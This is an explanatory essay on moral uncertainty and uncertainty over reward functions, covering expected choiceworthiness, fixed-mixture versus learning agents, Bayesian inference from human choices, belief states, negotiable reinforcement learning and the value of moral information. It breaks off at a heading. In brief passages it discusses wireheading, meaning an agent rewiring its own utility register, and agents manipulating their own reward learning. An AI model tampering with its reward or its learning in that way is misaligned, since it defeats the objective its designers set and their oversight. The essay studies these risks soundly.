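# Moral learning, the value of information, and uncertainty over reward functions

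## What are credences over ethical theories and reward functions, and what moves them?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even for someone who knows every relevant fact. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do either way, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she cannot tell whether she must give the money away or may eat out.

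An *ethical theory*, for this purpose, is anything that assesses her options. It can be a complete system, such as a form of utilitarianism, or a single claim, such as that killing is no worse than letting die. *Choiceworthiness* is how good an option is according to one theory. Alice's *credence* in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1, and her credences over rival theories sum to 1. Suppose she divides them between an impartial theory, under which a stranger's child counts for as much as she does, and a partial theory, which leaves far more room for her own life. With invented numbers:

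| Option | Impartial theory (credence 0.2) | Partial theory (credence 0.8) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Meal | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |

The last column is the sum of an option's choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by credence. For the nets, this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The nets score higher even though Alice thinks the meal is four times as likely to be the better choice, because much more is at stake if the impartial theory is right. The difference is small, and the meal has the higher total once her credence in the impartial theory drops below 2/11, about 0.18.

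Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A designer who isn't confident which reward function is right can spread credence over several candidates, as Alice does over her theories. The agent then chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do after each possible course of events. One policy, for example, is to read about the ethics of giving tonight, then donate if the arguments hold up and eat out if they don't.

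Adding across the rows of the table assumes that both theories measure choiceworthiness on the same scale. Philosophers dispute this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, because there is no obvious way to compare how bad four extra deaths are under utilitarianism with how bad killing is under a theory that forbids it. Some theories only classify acts as right or wrong, so they provide no amounts to compare.

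The exact values of the credences matter less, since MacAskill and colleagues think their reasoning still holds if credences are imprecise. They leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have. Elizabeth Harman, one of several philosophers whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, raises the more basic objection that moral credences should play no role. She argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies. The usual reply is that Alice has to decide somehow and has only her uncertain beliefs to decide with. That reply seems right for Alice, and at least as strong for a designer who must give a machine some objective.

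### Weights that stay fixed and weights that move

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, carried the philosophers' framework over to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. They treat each theory's choiceworthiness function W as a reward function, and where theories share a scale they combine them into one:

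R = Σᵢ CᵢWᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Most of their paper concerns theories that do not share a scale. For these, they design voting schemes and test them on small trolley problems. In both settings they assume the credences are "set and fixed", for instance by the designer's beliefs or by a survey of the people affected.

Ecoffet and Lehman train the agent in simulation under a wide variety of credences, so the designer can later change the credences without retraining it. Nothing the agent observes changes its credences, and it has no reason to plan for them to change. Ecoffet and Lehman leave an agent that revises its own credences to later research, and call it an ambitious direction.

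An agent of this kind is a *fixed-mixture agent*: it maximizes one reward, the average of the candidates under weights that never change. For some purposes fixed weights are exactly right. A factory manager who weighs speed against waste at 70 to 30 is stating a trade-off, and there is nothing further to find out. Credences are different, because, as Ecoffet and Lehman remark, they suggest that only one of the candidate reward functions may turn out to be the true one. If so, there is something to learn, and an agent can take that into account. A *learning agent* updates its credences on evidence and plans with those updates in view. Write h for a complete course of events and Wᵢ(h) for its total reward under candidate i. The two agents then score a policy π as follows:

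Fixed mixture: Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(h)

Learning: Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ P(i | h) Wᵢ(h)

The formulas differ only in that the constant Cᵢ is replaced by P(i | h), the credence the agent will have in candidate i after seeing h.

The blog post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the consequence with a delivery drone that carries a sandwich and is unsure whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose one utility function (in effect, a reward function) assigns 1 to delivery to the home, another assigns 1 to delivery to the office, and the drone has credence 1/2 in each. If the drone judges every plan by its current credences, flying to the home and flying to the office are each worth 1/2. Finding out where the customer is and then flying there is also worth only 1/2, because the current credences value either delivery at 1/2 regardless of what the drone learns. This drone won't find out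 if doing so uses any battery. A drone that judges the plan by the credences it will have afterwards values it at 1, minus the value of the battery used.

Daniel Dewey described agents of the second type in 2011 and called them value learners. An agent that judges its plans by the utility function it will have later might seem to have a motive to acquire one that is easy to satisfy. The post's answer is that the update is abstract, not physical. The rule P(i | h) defines which actions and observations may change the credences, so rewiring an internal register does not count as learning. This answer is fair but limited, because it relies heavily on whoever writes the rule.

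The idea is older than its use in AI. From 1975 on, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed a theory of "adaptive utility" for people who discover their own tastes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes it as statistical inference about an unknown value parameter. Someone who has never eaten a certain cheese predicts how much she will enjoy it, eats it, and uses the difference between her prediction and her enjoyment to adjust what she expects of the next piece. This gives her a reason to try things that look slightly worse than her favourite. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) calls such early exploration a form of investment that yields information. Exploration works here because she can correct her forecast once she has tasted the cheese, whereas Alice gets no comparable measure of how right it was to buy the nets.

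### Human choices as evidence about a reward function

Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment. Take the credence in each candidate, multiply it by the *likelihood* (how probable the observation would be if that candidate were the right one), and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′)

Here r is a candidate reward function, c is the observation, and the sum runs over all candidates r′. An observation that is equally probable under every candidate leaves every credence unchanged. A credence of 0 never changes, since any multiple of zero is zero, and neither does a credence of 1. *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law* concludes that in ethics, someone who starts between 0 and 1 stays a little uncertain after any finite amount of evidence.

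For reward functions the observation is usually something a person does, and the likelihood comes from a model of how people choose. In the *Boltzmann model*, people pick better options more often without always picking the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over the options the person had. The number β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person goes for the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the person almost never misses the best option. Statisticians know the same formula as the multinomial logit model or, for pairs of options, the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

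Suppose an assistant that plans Alice's meals gives equal credence to two reward functions, one dominated by taste and the other by cost. Alice picks the more expensive of two dishes. Her pick scores 2 higher than the alternative under the taste reward and 1 lower under the cost reward. With β = 1, the model gives her choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, under the taste reward and 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, under the cost reward. Because the credences started equal, the assistant's new credence in the taste reward is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If she makes a second, independent choice of the same kind, it rises to about 0.91.

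If she had picked the cheap dish instead, the credence would have fallen to about 0.14. Before she chooses, the assistant assigns probability 0.57 to the expensive dish and 0.43 to the cheap one. The average of 0.77 and 0.14 under those weights is 0.5, which is the assistant's starting credence. The expected credence after any Bayesian update equals the credence before it, so an agent can expect to learn something without expecting its credence to move in a particular direction on average.

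Many kinds of behaviour can be interpreted as choices that reveal a person's preferences. Jeon and colleagues list comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the state of a room, such as shoes that someone has lined up at the entrance. To learn from any of these, the robot needs to know which options the person was choosing from and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. When someone switches a robot off, the options were to press the button or to leave it alone. Pressing it therefore reveals a preference for the robot stopping there over whatever it was about to do.

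The assistant often has to guess which options Alice had, and a wrong guess makes the inference unreliable. If the cheap dish had sold out, Alice's choice would have had probability 1 under either reward, and the credence should have stayed at 0.5. The formula also goes wrong if the menu lists the cheap dish twice under two names. It then moves the credence to 0.84 instead of 0.77, although Alice has revealed nothing more. This happens because in the Boltzmann model, as in a family of other choice models, the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends looking for alternatives to the Boltzmann model and points to models in which people maximize a randomly perturbed utility.

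The value of β matters even more. Alice's choice moves the credence only to 0.54 if β = 0.1, but past 0.99 if β = 5. We also can't estimate β from the same choices without further assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what an agent of unknown rationality wants from its behaviour alone. As an extreme example, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. A person who reliably gets what she wants therefore behaves identically to one who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it, and we can tell them apart only by making an assumption about people.

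This matters in practice because developers train language models on people's comparisons of responses, and they still usually interpret those comparisons with the Boltzmann model and a single constant β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that human errors are not uniform noise. When told that Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. They propose having a language model estimate the probability that a bias produced each comparison, and lowering β where that estimate is high. On data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four, models trained with this adjustment chose biased answers less often than models trained without it. The result is encouraging,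 but it also supports Mindermann and Armstrong's point, because the correction relied on a view about good reasoning that came from outside the data.

### What could count as evidence for an ethical theory

The likelihood is much harder to state for ethical theories. The impartial and partial theories rank Alice's options, but neither predicts anything she will see or hear. She could survey what other people do with £20 and learn a lot about what they value without learning whether they are right.

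Arguments are more promising, and they are what changes most people's minds when they study ethics, but they fit Bayes' rule badly. Suppose Alice reads a valid argument that physical distance cannot affect the strength of a duty to help. Standard Bayesian theory describes an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every logical consequence of every premise. That reasoner gives the argument's validity probability 1 under each ethical theory, so learning that it is valid would not change the reasoner's credences. Alice may well be right to change her mind, even though she has learned no new fact about the world.

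London and Mohseni account for this difference by modeling reflection on one's values separately from the gathering of facts. A person starts with a coarse description of an option and splits it into finer ones. For example, an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange see only "divide it" or "fight over it" until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. One constraint still parallels the meal planner's arithmetic. A rational person should value an option now as much as she expects to value it after reflecting. If Alice expects an evening's thought to make the nets look better to her, she should value them more highly now. She can use this constraint to detect incoherent expectations, but not to work out how far a given argument should move her.

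MacAskill and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining *moral information* as anything that should change one's beliefs, or degrees of belief, about at least one fundamental moral proposition. Arguments, intuitions and experiences all qualify. The word "should" rules out flattery and brainwashing, which change moral beliefs without giving any reason to change them. The definition is deliberately neutral about what moral facts are and how anyone knows them, but it therefore supplies no likelihoods.

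MacAskill and colleagues calculate how far credences should move by treating expert opinion as a signal of known reliability. The head of a foundation has 1% credence that better conditions for farmed hens matter morally, and she believes that the majority opinion among philosophers is right on moral questions 90% of the time. If she consults the literature and finds that the majority thinks these conditions matter, the probability of a correct verdict is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and that of a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so her credence should rise to 0.009/0.108, or about 8.3%. If the majority thinks they don't matter, her credence should fall to about 0.11%. At 75% reliability, a favourable verdict would raise her credence only to 2.9%. Alice starts with a credence of 0.2 in the impartial theory, and a signal that is right 90% of the time would move it to about 0.69 or 0.03, depending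 on the verdict. At 0.03, she would go to the restaurant.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the 90%, and it is hard to say where such a figure could come from. We can score a weather forecaster's reliability by checking whether it rained, but we have no list of settled moral truths against which to score philosophers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's views, though they concede an objection from the philosopher Christian Tarsney that frequent changes may be a sign of overconfidence instead of learning. Without a record to check it against, the reliability figure is itself partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks philosophers are too easily impressed by clever arguments will assign a lower one.

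Research on *moral learning*, the study of how people acquire moral understanding, offers a partial solution. Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, observe that psychologists had studied the mechanisms of moral judgement for about fifteen years but had largely neglected how people learn them. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people learn them with the same general-purpose processes they use to learn about causes. The argument goes back to David Hume. People see one billiard ball strike another and come to expect a general pattern, though they never observe causation itself, and further experience corrects that expectation. Railton argues that moral beliefs also go beyond the evidence and that experience can correct them in a similar way.

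Railton's evidence comes largely from infants. Babies of four to six months who watch a puppet struggle up a hill tend to prefer a puppet that helps it over one that gets in its way. By eight months they prefer a puppet that hinders a hinderer, which is hard to explain as a simple liking for helpful movements. Young children begin by trusting adults and then adjust that trust to how accurate and well-meaning each adult is. Railton interprets these children as building models of other people in which harm and benefit matter for their own sake, and as revising those models when their expectations turn out to be wrong.

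Learning implies success, so Railton needs a standard of success that does not presuppose the correct ethical theory. He uses criteria that most theories share. Moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, should not rest on special authority, should guide thought and action, and should treat harm and benefit to others as relevant in themselves. If people's intuitions come from a process that tracks such features, an intuition that an act is wrong is more probable when the act is wrong than when it is not. This is a likelihood, at least in outline, so an intuition is a signal of the same form as the philosophers' verdict on the hens.

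This kind of learning would help Alice a good deal with anything that depends on what malaria is like for a child, because experience can correct her expectations about that. It would help less with the question she started from, because both of her theories can meet Railton's criteria. Even the partial theory can be impartial in the sense that matters to him, by permitting everyone alike to favour their own lives. The theories differ in how much weight they give a stranger's suffering in her decisions, and understanding that suffering better does not by itself settle how much weight it should have.

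Railton also holds that moral learning can produce moral concepts that no one had before. Bayes' rule, in the form given above, doesn't cover this because it only updates credences over a list of candidates fixed at the start. A theory that nobody has thought of isn't on the list, so in practice its credence is 0, and no evidence will raise it. Ecoffet and Lehman mention both updating credences and deriving new theories as work still to do. Deriving new theories looks harder, since an agent can only weigh evidence for a theory that it or someone else has already stated.

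## When is moral uncertainty equivalent to one fixed mixture of rewards?

If nothing will ever move an agent's credences, the agent loses nothing by averaging its candidate reward functions once and maximizing the average from then on. The proof is short. As before, Cᵢ is the credence in candidate i, h is a complete course of events and Wᵢ(h) is its total reward under candidate i. Write P(h | π, i) for the probability that policy π leads to h if candidate i is the right one. The expected choiceworthiness of the policy is

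V(π) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Σₕ P(h | π, i) Wᵢ(h)

Now suppose that nothing the agent can observe bears on which candidate is right. Each course of events then has the same probability whichever candidate is right, so P(h | π, i) is simply P(h | π). Since this no longer depends on i, we can add up in the other order:

V(π) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Σₕ P(h | π) Wᵢ(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(h)

The inner sum on the right is the average reward function. The policy therefore has the same value to the uncertain agent as to an agent that is certain the average is the right reward function. This holds for every policy, so both agents rank all policies the same way and choose the same one. The reordering works because expectation is linear, meaning the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

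Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this equivalence for an agent that watches an expert, forms credences about the expert's reward function and then chooses its own policy. Under a given policy, the value of starting in a state is a weighted sum of the rewards of all the states, where each state's weight is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and on how the environment responds, but not on the rewards, so averaging over reward functions only replaces each state's reward with its mean.

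Suppose a robot starts in a kitchen and can stay there or move to the hall for good, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Staying amounts to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to the kitchen. Moving at once amounts to 1 visit to the kitchen and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 discounted visit to the hall. The robot gives equal credence to two reward functions: a kitchen reward of 3 per visit to the kitchen, and a hall reward of 6 per visit to the hall. Staying is worth 6 under the kitchen reward and 0 under the hall reward, for an average of 3. Moving is worth 3 and 6, for an average of 4.5. The average reward function gives 1.5 per visit to the kitchen and 3 per visit to the hall, which again makes staying worth 3 and moving worth 4.5.

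Ramachandran and Amir's agent does all its learning from the expert before it picks a policy. The policy then selects actions based only on the physical state, so the proof applies. The blog post *You know you have to maximise 0.5R1+0.5R2* makes the same point with two readings of the 0.5. It could be the probability that R1 is the right reward function, or it could be how important R1 is. An agent that expects no more information about its reward function behaves the same way under both readings.

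The condition only concerns evidence about which reward function is right. Alice, who is choosing between bed nets and a meal, could keep her weights at 0.2 and 0.8 forever and still have a reason to check whether the charity delivers its nets, because the answer affects a donation's expected reward under the average reward function. The equivalence also holds if evidence arrives after the last decision, provided that the evidence doesn't affect how good the earlier choices were.

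The proof also doesn't supply a common scale for the candidates. It shows that an average can replace the uncertainty once a scale is chosen, whatever that scale is. Boutilier (2003) studied the same rule and called it "expected expected utility" because it takes one expectation over outcomes and another over utility functions. The rule's decisions depend on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying one function by ten leaves its ranking of options unchanged but gives it ten times the weight in the average.

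### What changes when the agent can look

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B. Act a is worth 10 if A is true, and act b is worth 10 if B is true. Each is worth nothing otherwise. Before acting, the agent can look, which reveals the true theory but reduces the agent's total reward by 1 under either theory.

A fixed-mixture agent values a at 6 and b at 4, so it takes a. Under the policy "look, then follow the answer", it expects to take a with probability 0.6, if the answer is A, and b with probability 0.4, if the answer is B. By the average reward function, this policy is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, or 4.2 after subtracting 1 for looking. Looking and then taking a whatever the answer would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the agent considers it a mistake to look and a further mistake to follow the answer.

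A learning agent scores the same policy at 9. If A is true, the look reveals this and the agent takes a, for 10. If B is true, it takes b, also for 10. Subtracting the cost leaves 9 either way. The 5.2 of the fixed-mixture agent is what the policy would earn before costs if the answers came up A 60% of the time but had nothing to do with the truth:

| True theory | Answer | Worth of following it | Probability if the answer is unrelated to the truth | Probability if looking reveals the truth |
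|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The proof fails here at the step that replaced P(h | π, i) with P(h | π). Under this policy, the course of events "look, see A, take a" has probability 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. Its overall probability is 0.6, but using 0.6 for both theories counts B's reward in worlds where B is false. The correct calculation still weights the theories by the prior credences 0.6 and 0.4, but it counts each theory's reward only in worlds where that theory is true. The policy also acts differently in those worlds because the evidence differs. If the agent always takes a, whatever it sees, both calculations give the same result.

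The gap shrinks gradually as the answer becomes less reliable. If the answer is right with probability q under either theory, following it is worth 10q − 1 to the learning agent and 3.8 + 0.4q under the average reward function. At q = 0.8, these values are 7 and 4.12. At q = 0.5, the answer carries no information, and both values are 4.

A perfectly reliable answer also reduces the problem of scale. After looking, the agent takes a if A is true and b if B is true, no matter how many units of A's choiceworthiness equal one of B's. But the agent still needs a common scale to decide whether to look.

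### Credences as part of the situation

An agent that plans for what it might learn has to keep track of its own credences as well as its physical surroundings. Two agents in the same room with the same options can have good reason to act differently if one has credence 0.6 in A and the other 0.95. At 0.95, act a has an expected value of 9.5, and looking is no longer worthwhile. The agent's current credences, treated as part of the situation it plans from, are its *belief state*.

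This idea comes from *Bayesian reinforcement learning*, in which an agent's belief assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know about its environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the standard model, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, to Duff (2002). In the model's basic form, the agent is unsure how the environment responds to its actions. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the belief to the reward function, and uses the term *hyper-state* for the physical state and the belief together.

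*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value equation for a known reward function. For an uncertain one, we put the credence-weighted reward in its place:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σᵢ bᵢ Wᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here s is the physical state, bᵢ is the current credence in candidate i, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The second sum runs over the possible next states s′, each of which includes what the agent sees there. The agent gets its new credences b′ by using Bayes' rule to update b on s′. The best action in this equation is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value, which depends on the credences the agent will have by then.

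With no discounting, the agent in the example reaches a belief state worth 10 whether looking shows A or B. Looking is therefore worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 9, compared with 6 for option a and 4 for option b. Looking never changes the fixed-mixture agent's belief (b′ = b), so its best option afterward is still a, worth 6, and looking is worth −1 + 6 = 5.

The average reward function is the first term in the brackets, so a learning agent values immediate reward exactly as a fixed-mixture agent with the same credences would. The two agents differ only in the value they assign to the future. An agent could therefore update on any evidence it receives but plan as if its credences would never change, in which case it would never give up reward to get evidence.

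Even the best policy in this sense usually achieves less than an agent that already knew the truth could. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the exploration an agent has to do early on. In the example, the best policy achieves 9 and the agent that knew the truth achieves 10.

Most of this literature assumes that the agent observes its rewards. Here the agent does not observe a reward of 10 when an act is right, so its evidence about whether A is true must come from another source. If it did observe its rewards, taking a once would reveal whether A is true, and an agent with several choices ahead could learn by acting.

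*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a robot learns about its reward function from other people. The robot moves on a grid of twelve squares and can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The robot starts out considering the two careers equally likely and can ask either of its parents, who in one version always agree. It has three possible belief states (certain of banking, certain of medicine, or evenly split), so with twelve squares there are 36 states to plan over.

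Going straight for the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Walking to the father, who stands nearer, and then acting on his answer takes three steps, so it yields 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues trained the robot by trial and error, and it learned to ask the father. A fixed-mixture robot would go for the money, because asking and following the answer is worth only 2.45 under the average reward function. The robot gains much less from asking than the agent with theories A and B gains from looking, because wrongly choosing banking loses a reward of only 1.

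Larger problems are much harder to solve. Credences can take any value between 0 and 1, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes the full equation as computationally intractable, though approximations exist. A designer with limited computing power might therefore settle for a fixed mixture even where evidence is available, but the proof would not justify that choice.

### One function over whole histories

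There is still a sense in which the learning agent maximizes a single fixed function. Bayes' rule allows us to replace Cᵢ P(h | π, i) with P(h | π) P(i | h), so the expected choiceworthiness of a policy becomes

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ P(i | h) Wᵢ(h)

This is the learning agent's score from the previous section. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the inner sum is one reward function defined on complete histories. The agent can work this function out in advance, and it never changes:

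| History | Value to the fixed-mixture agent | Value to the learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take a without looking | 6 | 6 |
| Take b without looking | 4 | 4 |
| Look, see A, take a | 5 | 9 |
| Look, see A, take b | 3 | −1 |
| Look, see B, take a | 5 | −1 |
| Look, see B, take b | 3 | 9 |

To the learning agent, b is worth 4, −1 or 9, depending on what came before it. No fixed reward for b, minus the penalty for any look, can reproduce all three values. A reward defined on states could do so only if the state included a record of the evidence, such as the belief state.

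Moral uncertainty therefore reduces to a fixed weighting of rewards for physical states and actions when no further evidence about the reward function will arrive, but not in general. It always reduces to a fixed weighting of each whole policy's values under the possible reward functions. For example, the policy "look, then follow the answer" achieves 9 whether A or B is true, so weighting the two cases by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 9.

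Philosophers usually apply the weights to options, which can be whole plans. A table like Alice's could include a row for looking, and that row's total would be right as long as each column showed what the plan achieves if that column's theory is true. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that philosophical proposals typically ignore that decisions are made in sequence, and that the theories in these proposals rank something like possible worlds, whereas a reinforcement learning agent takes many small actions. Their translation weights the reward for each small action by the credences. This causes no problem in their setting because they also hold the credences fixed, but the same formula would undervalue learning if the agent could learn.

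Any policy maximizes some function of histories, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to the rest. The history-based function therefore does not show that the two agents are alike. It also leaves out how the credences change. The substitution above assumes that the agent's actions can reveal which candidate is right but cannot make a candidate right, and Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the function alone whether an agent can manipulate its own learning.

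In some cases a reward on physical states does capture the value of learning, although it isn't the average. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an assistant whose designer will eventually tell it the true reward function. The assistant can learn nothing before then, and nothing it does affects when it hears. One of their illustrations is an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders. If the chance of hearing is p at every step, the assistant should until then maximize

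R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. E[R(s)] is the average reward of the state, and V*(s) is the most that an agent who knew the true reward function could achieve from there.

Suppose the kitchen can commit permanently to menu A or menu B, or stay uncommitted for now. The right menu gives a reward of 1 per step, the wrong menu and an uncommitted kitchen give 0, and γ is 0.9. With credence 0.6 in A, the average reward is 0.6 for a kitchen committed to A and 0 for an uncommitted one, so a fixed-mixture agent commits at once. Being committed to the right menu has a total discounted value of 10, so being committed to A has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Being uncommitted has a value of 9 once the agent learns which menu is right. If p = 0.5, R′ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.3 for the kitchen committed to A and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for the uncommitted one, so waiting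 is better. If p = 0.1, R′ is 1.14 for the committed kitchen and 0.9 for the uncommitted one, so committing is better. As p approaches 0, R′ approaches the average reward.

Here, the assistant's credences stay fixed until they jump to certainty. Before the jump, it has no evidence to remember, so it can choose the best action from the physical state alone. If hints arrived one by one, or if the assistant could ask for information, the best action would again depend on what it had seen so far.

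### Weights that follow accurate predictions

Weights on reward functions can also shift when nobody is learning which reward function is right. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as two states or a couple buying a household robot, who obtain a machine that will act for both of them. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about the world. Critch assumes they will want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other.

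A theorem by John Harsanyi suggests giving the machine a fixed weighted sum of the two utility functions. Critch shows that this can leave both parties worse off by their own estimates. In his example, a robot divides a cake between its two owners, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from an equal split.

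No fixed weights produce this policy. If each owner's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If the weights are more unequal, it always gives the whole cake to the owner with the larger weight. If one owner's weight is exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to the other owner, so the owner with the smaller weight gets at most half.

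Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the machine's observations. If the owners start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving the whole cake to the owner who predicted red now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. The machine must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party.

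The proof introduces an imaginary coin, tossed before the machine starts, with the parties' weights as its odds. The toss selects one party, whose beliefs about the world are then true and whose utility function counts. Since the machine cannot see the result, it faces the problem of a single agent with a hidden variable, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the parties share the same beliefs about the world, observations provide no evidence about the coin. The weights then stay fixed and the result is again Harsanyi's sum, for the same reason that the average reward function suffices when evidence is uninformative.

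In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested such a machine on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the odds in favour of the first party by 1/0.8, so eight in a row raised them about sixfold, and the machine turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, its first move did. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

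Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would judge its prospects over time. In the world without slips, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the machine turned, then dropped sharply. They worry that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

That temptation shows how this differs from learning which party is right. When the agent with theories A and B looks and sees that A is true, it learns that B is false, and a supporter of B who accepts the evidence should agree. Seeing that the cake looks red doesn't show that either owner deserves it more. The owner who lost the bet wants the cake as much as before, and the only reason to accept the outcome is the earlier agreement. Likewise, being right about the ice has no bearing on which goal is worth reaching.

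Critch mentions an interpretation in which the coin is real, so that some hidden fact determines both how the world works and what one ought to pursue. He finds this somewhat unnatural because it mixes claims about what is and what ought to be. But he suggests that a person who implicitly follows such a policy might experience a shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. If so, a feeling of moral discovery would be weak evidence that the person had learned anything about ethics.

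The gains from the bet also depend on whose beliefs we use. The owners' expectations add up to 54, although the cake is never worth more than 40 to them together. Giving it all to one owner yields a total of 30, whatever its colour, and an outsider who thought red and green equally likely would expect 15 for each owner instead of 20. Critch's argument is about what the parties would agree to, which depends on their own beliefs. It assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one of them has better information, sharing it might remove the reason to bet, and Critch lists the exchange of information among the open problems.

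Designers need to know whether their weights are credences or negotiated shares of control. Suppose a designer takes the weights from a survey, as Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, and 70% of respondents favour one theory. If the 0.7 is a credence, it should change when the agent meets a good argument against the theory, but not when the theory's supporters prove good at forecasting the weather. If the 0.7 is the supporters' share of control, it should rise when they correctly forecast something the other side had thought unlikely. An argument against their theory should not change it unless the two sides had disagreed about whether such an argument would turn up.

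## How much is moral information worth?

An agent whose weights are credences can work out how much an answer is worth before it hears the answer. The *value of information* is the expected value of deciding after learning something, minus that of deciding now:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ E[W(a) | e] − maxₐ E[W(a)]

Here a ranges over the options and e over the possible answers. E[W(a)] is an option's expected choiceworthiness under the agent's current credences, and E[W(a) | e] is its expected choiceworthiness under the credences the agent would have after learning answer e. Each "max" picks the best option at that point. Decision analysts use this formula to value information about facts such as tomorrow's weather. MacAskill and colleagues apply it to moral information, and they know of no earlier attempt to do so.

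Alice, for example, has credence 0.2 in the impartial theory, and the bed nets currently beat the meal by 3.6 to 3.4. Suppose she can consult a source that names the correct theory 90% of the time. She should expect it to name the impartial theory with probability 0.26 and the partial theory with probability 0.74:

| Option | If the answer is "impartial" (0.26) | If the answer is "partial" (0.74) | Average |
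|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 7.54 | 2.22 | 3.6 |
| Meal | 1.92 | 3.92 | 3.4 |
| Better of the two | 7.54 | 3.92 | 4.86 |

If she has to choose now, the best she can do is the higher of the first two averages, 3.6. If she waits for the answer, she can buy the nets after one answer and the meal after the other, for an average of 4.86. The source is therefore worth 1.26 to her. A source that was never wrong would be worth 1.6.

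### Why free information cannot lower expected value

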